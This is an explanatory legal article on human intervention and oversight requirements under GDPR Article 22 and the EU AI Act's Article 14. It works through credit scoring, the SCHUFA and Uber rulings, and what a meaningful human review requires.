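# Human intervention and override requirements in the GDPR and the EU AI Act

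## What do the two laws require, and when do they apply?

Human intervention and override requirements are legal rules that require organisations using automated systems to ensure that a person can step in. The European Union's two main ones are Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Article 14 of the AI Act. Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that a machine makes alone, and gives that person a right to have a human review the result. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can supervise them in use, override their outputs and stop them. Article 22 has applied since May 2018. Article 14 is already law, but nobody has to comply with it before December 2027.

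Suppose a woman applies for a consumer loan on her bank's website. A program the bank bought from a software company calculates a score from her income and payment record. The score falls below the bank's threshold, and the website rejects her application within seconds, before any employee has seen it.

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. A bank can bring an employee into the decision before it goes out, and if that employee has a real say (a test with its own case law), Article 22 no longer applies. Or it can leave the decision to the program if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, she has explicitly consented,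 or a law authorises it. A bank that relies on contract or consent must offer her at least human intervention, a chance to give her point of view and a way to contest the refusal. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) calls the employee who takes part beforehand a human "in the loop", and the one who comes in only at the applicant's request a human "out of the loop".

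Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the software company to design the scoring program so that people at the bank can oversee it effectively while it is in use, which includes being able to disregard a particular score or shut the program down. This requirement applies whether or not anyone complains. Article 14 doesn't give the applicant a right to request anything, and it doesn't oblige anyone to check her application in particular. In the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, remote biometric identification (recognising faces at a distance, for instance) is the only use for which people must confirm individual results before anyone acts on them, and there are exceptions for police and border authorities.

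### The actors, and what makes a system high-risk

Under the GDPR, the applicant is the data subject, the person the data describe, and the bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Under the AI Act, according to the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the software company is the provider because it develops the system and places it on the market under its own name. The bank is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The Act has no single word for the employee who monitors the system. It refers to "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", for which "overseer" is a convenient shorthand.

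One organisation can hold several of these roles. A bank that writes its own scoring program and puts it into service under its own name is the provider, deployer and controller. The roles can also be split between organisations. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, a list of examples for companies, treats a credit agency as the deployer when it runs the scoring system and passes the results to lenders. The overseer may then work at the agency, while only people at the bank could reverse the refusal.

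Whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act depends on its intended purpose, and it can qualify under either of two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Credit scoring falls under point 5(b) of this annex, which covers systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness or establish a credit score, except those used to detect fraud. Annex I lists EU product safety laws. A system is high-risk under this annex if it is a product covered by those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment (a check against the legal requirements). Medical devices are the standard example.

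The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk classification in May 2026, and its examples show that a system can be high-risk even when a human makes the final decision. A program that assesses claims for unemployment benefit is high-risk even if it only makes a recommendation to a case handler. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, does not apply when a bank has a loan officer genuinely decide every application. The bank's scoring program is still high-risk under the AI Act, however, and will have to meet Article 14 of that Act.

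According to the European Commission's examples, point 5(b) does not cover software that values collateral, or software that handles complaints after a credit decision without itself assessing creditworthiness. If an applicant contests a loan refusal, Article 14 may therefore not apply to the tool that sorts her complaint. This does not affect any right she has to human intervention under Article 22(3).

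### Where the rules come from

Before the GDPR, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated them, and it listed creditworthiness among its examples. The right had little effect in practice. Drawing on earlier scholarship, Lazcoz and de Hert write that it was poorly understood, that authorities rarely enforced it and that organisations easily avoided it. Some lawyers considered it a second-class right.

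When the GDPR replaced the directive in 2018, Article 22 kept the core of the old rule and added an express right to human intervention. One scholar compared Article 22 to Swiss cheese because its exceptions are so broad. Lazcoz and de Hert wrote in 2022 that neither the old rule nor Article 22 had ever been central to a case before the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The Court first ruled on Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about credit scores.

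Article 14 of the AI Act has a separate origin in the Commission's policy work on AI. The Commission's 2020 White Paper proposed mandatory human oversight for high-risk applications and gave examples of four forms: only a human could refuse a social security claim; a machine could refuse a credit card application if a human could review the refusal afterwards; a passenger could stop a driverless car; and designers could build in limits, such as making the car stop by itself in poor visibility. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU's two legislative bodies, the Parliament and the Council, adopted it in 2024. The final Article 14 does not prescribe a form of oversight for each use. It requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider decides on the measures and builds them into the system where technically feasible, or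 specifies them for the deployer to carry out.

Article 14 of the AI Act reaches further than Article 22 of the GDPR. As Lazcoz and de Hert point out, the safeguards of Article 22 apply only when a system is in use. The software company that sold the bank its scoring program has no duties under Article 22 unless it also acts as a controller. Under the AI Act, before the first sale, the company must consider the person who will oversee the program.

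### Why require a human at all?

The AI Act's most explicit reason for human oversight is catching errors. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer should be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". In the loan case, an employee might notice that the missed payments on the applicant's record came from a bank's mistake. This justification is empirical and holds only if people spot a useful share of the machine's errors without adding as many of their own.

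Another reason for human intervention is respect for the person. Lazcoz and de Hert draw on the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove, who compared life among databases to Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man must deal with an authority that neither reasons nor listens. They also find a related worry in the preparatory documents for the 1995 directive, that citizens would lose control over decisions affecting them, which supports letting people contest those decisions before a human. This reason would apply even if a scoring program were perfectly accurate. The applicant may have a claim to a hearing even if it doesn't change the decision, but she has hardly been given one if an employee merely reads the score back to her.

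Lazcoz and de Hert rank accountability as the most important reason for human intervention. The GDPR makes the controller responsible for lawful processing and requires it to be able to show that it complies. On their reading, human intervention prevents an organisation from handing its responsibility to a machine along with its decisions. They would treat it less as an individual right and more as a procedural duty, which the controller plans and documents in a data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. Their argument is partly practical, because an individual right gives little insight into whether the human did anything useful, and the applicant has no specific right to learn whether a human took part at all.

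These reasons may call for different people. Someone who can be held accountable for a decision may be unable to find its errors, and someone who listens patiently may have no power to change the decision.

### Authority and ability

Much of the argument about both laws concerns the gap between authority and ability. Authority is the formal power to change an outcome, and ability is having the information, skill, time and incentives to use that power well. A loan officer may have full authority to override the score but see only the number, have a few minutes per file, and know that a manager will ask about every override but never about an acceptance. Lazcoz and de Hert similarly describe the typical case as people under pressure receiving risk rankings whose rationale they cannot question. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, makes the problem worse.

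The AI Act addresses overseers' ability, but its demands are moderate. Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers can understand and interpret it and remain aware of automation bias. The special rule on biometric identification calls for people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The 2021 proposal would have required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations, whereas the adopted text has them "properly understand" the relevant ones. Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 of the GDPR mentions the time or incentives an overseer should have. Article 22(3) provides for human intervention but does not describe the person who should intervene.

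The Act's general duty on AI literacy changed in 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of knowledge. They now have to take measures that support it, and the new Article 4 states that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that deployers of high-risk systems must still meet the stricter competence and training requirements of Article 26(2), so the change should in principle not affect the people who oversee a credit-scoring system.

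### The timetable

The literacy change came with the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those for systems under Annex III, including credit scoring, will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for products under Annex I will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed the change in November 2025 as part of a larger package on digital law. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the legislators separated the AI part and fast-tracked it so that the new dates would take effect before the old deadline.

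The official reasons were that national authorities were not ready and technical standards were missing. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the Union has formally recognised, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for such standards in 2023. *AI Act* (2025), a research note by European Parliament staff updated in October 2026, reports that these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had since produced one standard, on quality management. Providers therefore still have no harmonised standard for human oversight.

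The Omnibus left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but altered how oversight rules will apply to some products. The high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission can limit specific requirements, including Article 14, where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection.

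Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market or in service before the relevant start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly from that date on. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) interprets this as a cut-off of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model. If the software company lawfully sold one copy of its scoring program in 2026, it can still sell the program to other banks in 2029 without meeting Article 14, as long as the design stays the same.

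An older system loses its exemption if it undergoes a significant change. A recital in the original Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, equates this in substance with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The definition fits older systems badly because most of them will never have had a conformity assessment under the Act. It is unclear, for example, whether routine retraining of a credit model on new borrowers would end the exemption.

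Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, whether or not the design has changed. A benefits office's old scoring system will therefore eventually come under Article 14, though a private bank's old system may never be covered.

None of these dates affects Article 22, so an applicant whom a program refuses today can already invoke it. The Omnibus restates that the AI Act leaves the GDPR unchanged, apart from special rules on bias detection and supervised testing. Amendments to the GDPR, including Article 22, are still under negotiation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026.

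## When is a decision "solely automated"?

Article 22 covers the refusal of the applicant's loan only if it is a decision, is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects. The leading case on all three conditions is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice's ruling on credit scores. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The Court reads the word broadly, partly because the preamble says that a decision "may include a measure". An organisation can therefore make a decision about someone without sending a letter or ending a contract.

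Legal effects are changes to a person's rights or status, such as the loss of a contract, the denial of housing benefit or a refusal of entry at a border. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. Refusals of credit, jobs, health care or university places are the usual examples, while most targeted advertising does not qualify.

Profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, is neither necessary nor sufficient for Article 22 to apply. If a computer issues a speeding fine on camera evidence alone, the decision is automated but involves no profiling. If a bank profiles a loan applicant and a loan officer then decides, the decision is not solely automated.

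Most disputes are about the word "solely". If it were read literally, any organisation could avoid Article 22 by having an employee click a button before each decision goes out.

### A prohibition or a right to invoke?

Article 22(1) gives people a "right not to be subject to" these decisions. If people have to invoke this right, a bank may refuse applicants by machine until one objects, whereas a prohibition would make even the first automated refusal unlawful unless an exception applies.

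The Article 29 Working Party, through which the EU's data protection authorities coordinated before the GDPR took effect, interpreted the "right" not to be subject to solely automated decisions as a prohibition in its 2017 draft guidelines. Meyer reports in *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?* that at least two leading privacy lawyers disagreed. The European Banking Federation wanted the guidelines to follow the word "right". It argued in *Automated individual decision-making and profiling* (2017) that human decisions are often biased too and that automation can make them fairer. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, warned in *Article 29 guidelines on profiling and automated decision making* (2017) that a ban would deter useful technology and push organisations to over-use consent.

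The structure of Article 22 supports the regulators' reading, although the wording of paragraph 1 favours the critics. Article 22(2) lists the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and the list would have little purpose if such decisions were always allowed until someone objected. The Working Party kept its reading in the final guidelines of February 2018. Lazcoz and de Hert report that most legal scholars agreed with it. District courts in The Hague and Amsterdam also followed it.

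The Court of Justice held in SCHUFA that Article 22(1) lays down "a prohibition in principle", and that nobody has to invoke it individually for an infringement to exist. This matters because many people would never invoke it. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* cites an April 2026 survey of people in the Netherlands, almost 40% of whom were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in. The Commission's proposed amendment would redraft Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are permitted.

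### What counts as meaningful involvement

The Working Party's guidelines (WP251) also contain the test that regulators use for "solely", which the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. A controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, a decision is not solely automated if the system only recommends an outcome and a person reviews the recommendation and takes other factors into account before deciding. Controllers should also record in their data protection impact assessment how far and at what stage humans take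 part.

WP251 does not say how often a reviewer has to disagree with the program. A loan officer who confirms every refusal for a month may be rubber-stamping, or the program may have been right every time. A regulator can't tell which from the rate of agreement alone, so it has to look at what information she had and how she used it.

The AEPD recommends examining a reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence, all of which an inspector can check. The first criterion is formal power. A prison officer, for example, can change neither a computer's prediction of reoffending in a parole file nor the judge's decision, so the officer's presence does not count as human involvement. Reviewers also need training that fits the case. Only a health professional in the relevant specialty can make an informed challenge to an automated diagnosis.

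An organisation that has spent heavily on a system may undermine its reviewers' independence by discouraging them from questioning it, limiting how many outputs they may dispute, or penalising them for disputing one. Even without such pressure, reviewers may be less diligent because they habitually defer to the system. The AEPD therefore recommends continuous checks on the review process and, in some cases, more than one reviewer.

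Finally, reviewers need the means to act, including time, information, suitable software and a procedure that lets them step in before the decision takes effect. If a system wrongly stops a passenger from boarding a flight, a review the next morning comes too late. The AEPD also gives an example of an impossible workload, in which someone must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day and so has to read and analyse 21 pages a minute.

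The AEPD published these criteria in a blog post, which does not bind courts. They still go well beyond WP251, which mentions authority and competence but not time or pressure from managers. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has taken a similar approach. Its draft guidance, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on the guidelines, academic literature, some court decisions, its staff's experience and, for clarification, Article 14 of the AI Act. The final version of July 2025 requires human assessors to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

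### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions.

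OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in 2018. The commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision, given that the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Wiesbaden court worried about a gap in protection. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people subject to an automated decision are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ this information. The lender might have to, but generally would not have it. The CJEU agreed that there would be a gap and saw a risk of circumvention. If a score counted as merely a preparatory act, it would escape the requirements of Article 22 even though it largely determined whether someone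 got a loan.

The Court then went through the three conditions. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The second condition needed little argument because everyone agreed that SCHUFA was profiling people, and the Wiesbaden court had described the scoring as automated in its question. For the third, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected the consumer significantly. The Court concluded that calculating the score was itself a decision, at least where the recipient draws strongly on it to establish, carry out or end a contract.

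The agency may therefore produce such scores only under one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* explains that the duty to comply falls on the credit agency, not just the lender. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

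As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the judgment treats the score as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behave. If SCHUFA sent the same score for one person to two banks, it might be a decision with respect to the bank that follows it but not the one that treats it as one factor among many. Aussiedlerbote's *Schufa score must not be decisive for creditworthiness* quotes SCHUFA's announcement that the "vast majority" of its customers would not have to adapt their processes. In the same report, Christoph Ritzer, a data protection lawyer, saw a "considerable dilemma" for lenders, who might have to ask applicants for proof of income and other documents again.

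### Uber and Ola: what did the reviewers do?

In April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of a human reviewer, which the Court did not have to do in SCHUFA. Four Uber drivers had brought the case after Uber deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final.

Uber argued that people had made these decisions. Its software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and a specialised risk team then investigated each signal. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's argument and found that there had been meaningful human intervention.

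The appeal court heard a similar description and rejected it for three of the four drivers, for reasons summarised in BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Internal protocols required the employees to analyse facts beyond the software's output, but Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced these particular decisions. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before deactivating the account, and the court found that this made actual human intervention sufficiently plausible.

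On paper, Uber's procedure was better than many, because it required two people to agree and instructed them to look beyond the software. The appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure had been followed in the individual case, and a company that relies on its reviewers should expect to have to produce it. The interview is imperfect evidence, though, because it can be a formality, and an employee could study a driver's trip records carefully without calling anyone. WP251 doesn't require a reviewer to speak to the person affected.

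On the same day, the court ruled on requests by other Uber drivers and by drivers for Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, for information about how the platforms' systems treated them. The outcome depended partly on whether those systems made automated decisions. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes that the court classed as automated decisions across the three rulings: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating "fraud probability scores" and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud. Ola had to disclose meaningful information about its fraud scores and its profiles of drivers' earnings.

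The rulings also show how small decisions can together meet the significance threshold. EU Law Analysis (2021) reports that the district court found Uber's drivers had not adequately explained why being matched with passengers affected them significantly. On appeal, the court considered the cumulative effect of Uber's pricing. A single fare hardly matters, but the AI Incident Database quotes the court as describing "successive decisions, each with financial consequences", which together determine what a driver can earn.

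Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

A much larger sanction followed in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily suspended accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently closed accounts when ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed.

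The fine doesn't establish how good a human review has to be, because the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case. Uber disputes part of this, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to a Reuters report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*. The timing of human review matters for temporary suspensions, because the authority treated the suspension as a decision in its own right. A driver whom the software suspends on Monday and a human reinstates on Thursday has lost three days' income from the platform.

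### Credit scores after SCHUFA

National courts and regulators have since had to decide what drawing strongly on a score means in practice, and in Germany they disagree. The Higher Regional Court of Stuttgart held that generating a credit score is profiling, not automated decision-making, because it is separate from the decision on the contract. Reed Smith's *IT Data Protection Update Germany* (2026) describes a "clash of courts". The Stuttgart view is compatible with SCHUFA only if the company that received the score did not draw strongly on it.

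The Bremen Regional Court, by contrast, awarded €1,000 in damages to a man who could not rent a home or get insurance because of his SCHUFA score. It held that an automated score is not permitted if it has a negative legal impact on the person, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*.

The Wiesbaden administrative court that had referred the SCHUFA case ruled in November 2025 that the agency must explain how it calculated an individual score. SCHUFA had given a consumer a score of 85.96% without disclosing the factors and weights behind it, and a lender then rejected the consumer's application, as PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may take a narrower view. At a hearing in June 2026, its judges indicated that they would probably overturn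 a Dresden ruling that had given consumers broad rights to information from SCHUFA. Their preliminary view, according to Ad Hoc News, was that a comprehensive right exists only where there is automated decision-making. This would make the Article 22 threshold even more important, since a consumer whose case falls outside it could also lose the right to an explanation.

In September 2025, Austria's regulator prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on a complainant's score for use in automated decisions unless the complainant consents, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The order followed complaints initiated by the privacy organisation noyb. To obey such an order, an agency must know how its customers use its scores. Earlier that year, an Austrian court found that a credit agency had given a consumer too little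 information about the logic of its automated decisions, as PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports.

### The incentive to add a signature

Article 22 gives organisations a reason to put a human into the process whether or not that person improves the decisions. Suppose one bank refuses loans entirely by machine. It needs an exception and must provide the safeguards attached to it, including human intervention on request. A second bank uses the same program but pays a clerk to confirm each refusal. If the clerk's involvement means the decisions are not solely automated, the second bank owes its applicants none of these safeguards under Article 22. Its applicants may be worse off than the first bank's, because a clerk has looked at their cases only hurriedly and they have no right under Article 22 to demand a proper review.

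Sparing a bank the additional duties when competent people decide each case is a reasonable incentive, because their review removes much of the danger that Article 22 addresses. But careful review costs far more than a click, and an outsider can hardly tell the two apart. WP251 treats the clerk's click as no involvement, so a bank that relies on one is breaking the law, though an applicant would usually need a regulator or a lawsuit to find that out. Even the Uber drivers, who went to court, lost at first instance because the court relied on Uber's description of its own procedure.

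SCHUFA partly prevents companies from avoiding the rules on solely automated decisions by having a person sign off. When a lender's clerks follow scores bought from an agency in almost all cases, the agency's score is itself a decision, even if clerks sign the refusals. The agency can't cite the lender's staff as human involvement, and the applicant can ask the agency for an explanation. For this arrangement, the Court looks at how closely outcomes track scores, which is easier to establish than what a clerk was thinking.

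The SCHUFA judgment helps applicants less if the bank runs the scoring program itself, as in the loan example. The Court's argument about a gap in protection concerned three parties: the applicant, a company that has the information and another that makes the contract. A bank that calculates its own scores has the information. Its applicants can still argue that "decision" has the same broad meaning everywhere and that the risk of circumvention is the same, but the Court did not have to decide this in SCHUFA. If that argument fails, they depend on the WP251 test and on evidence about the bank's employees.

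The Court also did not say how often a lender must follow a score to draw "strongly" on it. Refusing almost all applicants with insufficient scores is enough. If loan officers approve one in five of these applicants, the score alone no longer determines the outcome, though it still accounts for most refusals. A lender might reach that rate through careful review, or by telling staff to approve a quota of borderline files with little scrutiny.

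A lender can also reduce the weight of a credit score without involving humans. Its own program can combine the agency's score with income, rent and employment history, so that no single input is decisive. If the program refuses the loan, that refusal is a solely automated decision, and the lender must comply with Article 22. But the agency's score may no longer count as a decision, in which case the applicant must again ask the lender to explain a score that the lender can't explain.

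### When a filter decides who reaches a human

The hardest cases are processes in which people do real work, but only on the files a machine passes to them. For example, an employer might receive 10,000 applications for a handful of jobs. A program rejects 9,800, and recruiters carefully read the remaining 200 and interview the best candidates. The program alone made nearly all the rejections, even though the employer can truthfully say that a human makes every hiring decision.

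Whether Article 22 applies depends on what counts as the decision. The more convincing view is that each rejection is a decision, which means 9,800 people were subject to a solely automated one. The alternative is to count only the final choice of whom to hire, which humans made. But the process ended at the filter for rejected applicants, so nothing recruiters did later could have helped them. WP251 also supports treating each rejection as a decision. Its example of a heavily oversubscribed job treats the automated sifting itself as automated decision-making, which the employer may be able to justify as necessary for a contract. SCHUFA provides further support, because the court refused to treat an early step as merely preparatory when it largely determines the outcome.

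A ranking is harder to classify than a rejection. Suppose the program sorts all 10,000 applicants and the recruiters read from the top until they have found enough good candidates. The program rejects nobody, and the applicant in place 4,000 is formally still under consideration when the employer fills the last job. The test from SCHUFA could cover her if a low rank almost always means that nobody reads the application. But to show this, she would need to know her rank and where the recruiters stopped, and she is unlikely to know either.

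Lenders can also have the program approve good applications immediately and send all others to a loan officer. Every refusal then involves a human, and the refusals fall outside Article 22 if that officer has the time and power to decide differently. But the officer knows that the program did not approve any of the files they see, so the AEPD's criteria on independence and diligence are particularly relevant.

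In fraud detection, an automated filter can select people for human investigation. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to identify people who might be committing fraud with benefits, allowances or taxes. Lazcoz and de Hert note that in 2020 the District Court of The Hague considered a risk report's effect on a person's private life to be significant. The court expressly left open whether such a report met the GDPR's definition of an automated decision, because it was reviewing the legislation under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. An investigator who later clears someone has made a human decision about fraud, but the system selected that person for investigation.

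## When may a machine decide alone, and what human review must follow?

A bank may let a program refuse loans without meaningful human involvement only if one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2) of the GDPR applies: contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent. Otherwise the refusal is unlawful, however accurate the program is, and a later human review doesn't make it lawful.

The exception the bank relies on also determines which safeguards it must give the applicant. Those in Article 22(3), including human intervention, apply only if the bank relies on contract or consent. If it relies on a law, that law must contain its own "suitable measures" to protect her, but these need not include a human reviewer.

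### Contract, law and consent

The contract exception suits a lender best, because it also covers the stage before a contract exists. A bank can't responsibly lend without assessing whether the applicant is likely to repay, but the current dispute over reform is about whether a program has to make that assessment. The exception's wording refers to a contract between the data subject and "a" data controller, so an agency such as SCHUFA, which has no contract with the applicant, could argue that its score is necessary for her contract with the bank.

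Legal authorisation mostly serves public bodies. Under section 155(4) of Germany's Fiscal Code, tax offices may issue assessments entirely by computer if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can bring in an official before the decision by filling in a free-text field on the return, whereas Article 22(3) of the GDPR provides for human intervention only after the decision. In France, the Constitutional Council accepted fully automated administrative decisions in 2018, but it ruled out relying solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control and validation.

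Consent must be explicit, so a line in the bank's general terms isn't enough. It must also be freely given, and the applicant must be able to withdraw it. A bank that turns away everyone who declines automated processing can hardly claim that the rest agreed freely. It will probably need a loan officer for applicants who decline, which reduces the saving from automation. Employers and public authorities have even more trouble relying on consent, since few people are in a position to refuse them.

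### Sensitive data

Article 22(4) sets a stricter rule for data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, and for genetic data and biometric data that identify someone. An organisation may base a solely automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases. Contractual necessity is never enough, so a life insurer that wants a program to price policies from medical questionnaires needs explicit consent, even though it can't price them without health data.

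In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice held that the category also includes data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly, such as the name of a partner from which a reader can infer someone's sexual orientation. Payments to a union, a church or a clinic reveal similar facts, so a lender's scoring program that reads current-account transactions may come under Article 22(4) even if nobody asked the applicant about her religion or health. A bank could filter out these payments before scoring, but the GDPR sets no standard for how reliable the filter must be.

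According to the GDPR's preamble, solely automated decisions with significant effects should not concern children. The article itself contains no such ban, so the Article 29 Working Party did not treat these decisions as absolutely prohibited. It recommended that organisations, as a rule, not use the three exceptions for children.

### What the reviewer has to do

Article 22(3) describes the review only as "human intervention on the part of the controller", so the reviewer acts for the bank and may be its employee. The applicant has no right to an outside arbiter at this stage, though she can still complain to a regulator or go to court. The Working Party's guidelines apply much the same test to this reviewer as to one who takes part before the decision, so a call-centre agent who can only read out the refusal doesn't qualify. The guidelines also require the review to cover anything the applicant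 adds.

Article 22 does not forbid the reviewer from starting with the program's result, and this is hard to avoid because the applicant is contesting that result. But the reviewer must also look beyond it. If an employee confirmed every refusal without looking further, each confirmation would itself be a decision without meaningful human involvement, and the applicant could demand human intervention again, indefinitely. The review must therefore meet at least the standard of human involvement that would have kept the original decision outside Article 22. There is a good case for expecting more, because the reviewer has a specific objection to answer, unlike a loan officer working through the day's applications.

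To answer an applicant's challenge, the reviewer needs the evidence behind the score. If the applicant claims that the missed payments on her record were the bank's mistake, the reviewer has to see the payment history. This is difficult when the bank bought the score from an agency. After SCHUFA, the agency's score may itself be a decision, so the applicant may be able to demand human intervention there as well. Only the agency's employee can correct the score and only the bank's employee can grant the loan, but Article 22(3) doesn't require either to involve the other.

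Article 22(3) also leaves open whether the reviewer must decide the application afresh or only look for errors. It doesn't require the bank to use a reviewer who hasn't already handled the file, or to give reasons for upholding a refusal, and asking for a review doesn't suspend the decision. Under the GDPR's general rules, the request is free and the bank has one month to respond, which it can extend by two more in complex cases. An applicant who needed the loan to buy a flat may lose the flat while waiting.

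Two newer directives settle some of these points for particular sectors. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, so the right applies even if a clerk signs each refusal. The consumer can obtain an explanation, express a view, and have both the assessment and the lending decision reviewed. The Platform Work Directive of 2024, which must be in national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a substantiated written reply within two weeks.

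### Human review of airline passenger matches

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, June 2022), the Court of Justice described human review in much more detail under another law, the EU directive on passenger name records. Airlines send these booking records to a special unit in each member state, where software compares them with databases and predetermined criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Before the unit passes on a match, one of its officers must review it individually by non-automated means.

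The Court cited European Commission figures on how these reviews ended. In 2018 and 2019, officers rejected the matches for at least five out of six people the software had identified, so they were clearly not approving matches automatically. The figures aren't enough to tell whether the officers rejected the right matches. Officers searching for a few criminals among millions of travellers also have reason to expect most matches to be wrong, while an employee reviewing loan refusals may expect most of them to be right.

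Because so many matches are false, the Court held that member states must give the units enough staff and equipment to review them. Officers need clear, objective criteria for checking whether a match points to someone involved in serious crime and whether the automated processing was non-discriminatory. The units must document these reviews so that others can check that they were lawful. If an officer's conclusion differs from the automated result, the authorities that receive the results must, where relevant, prefer the officer's.

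The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention, partly because officers can't review a match effectively if they can't find out why the program produced it.

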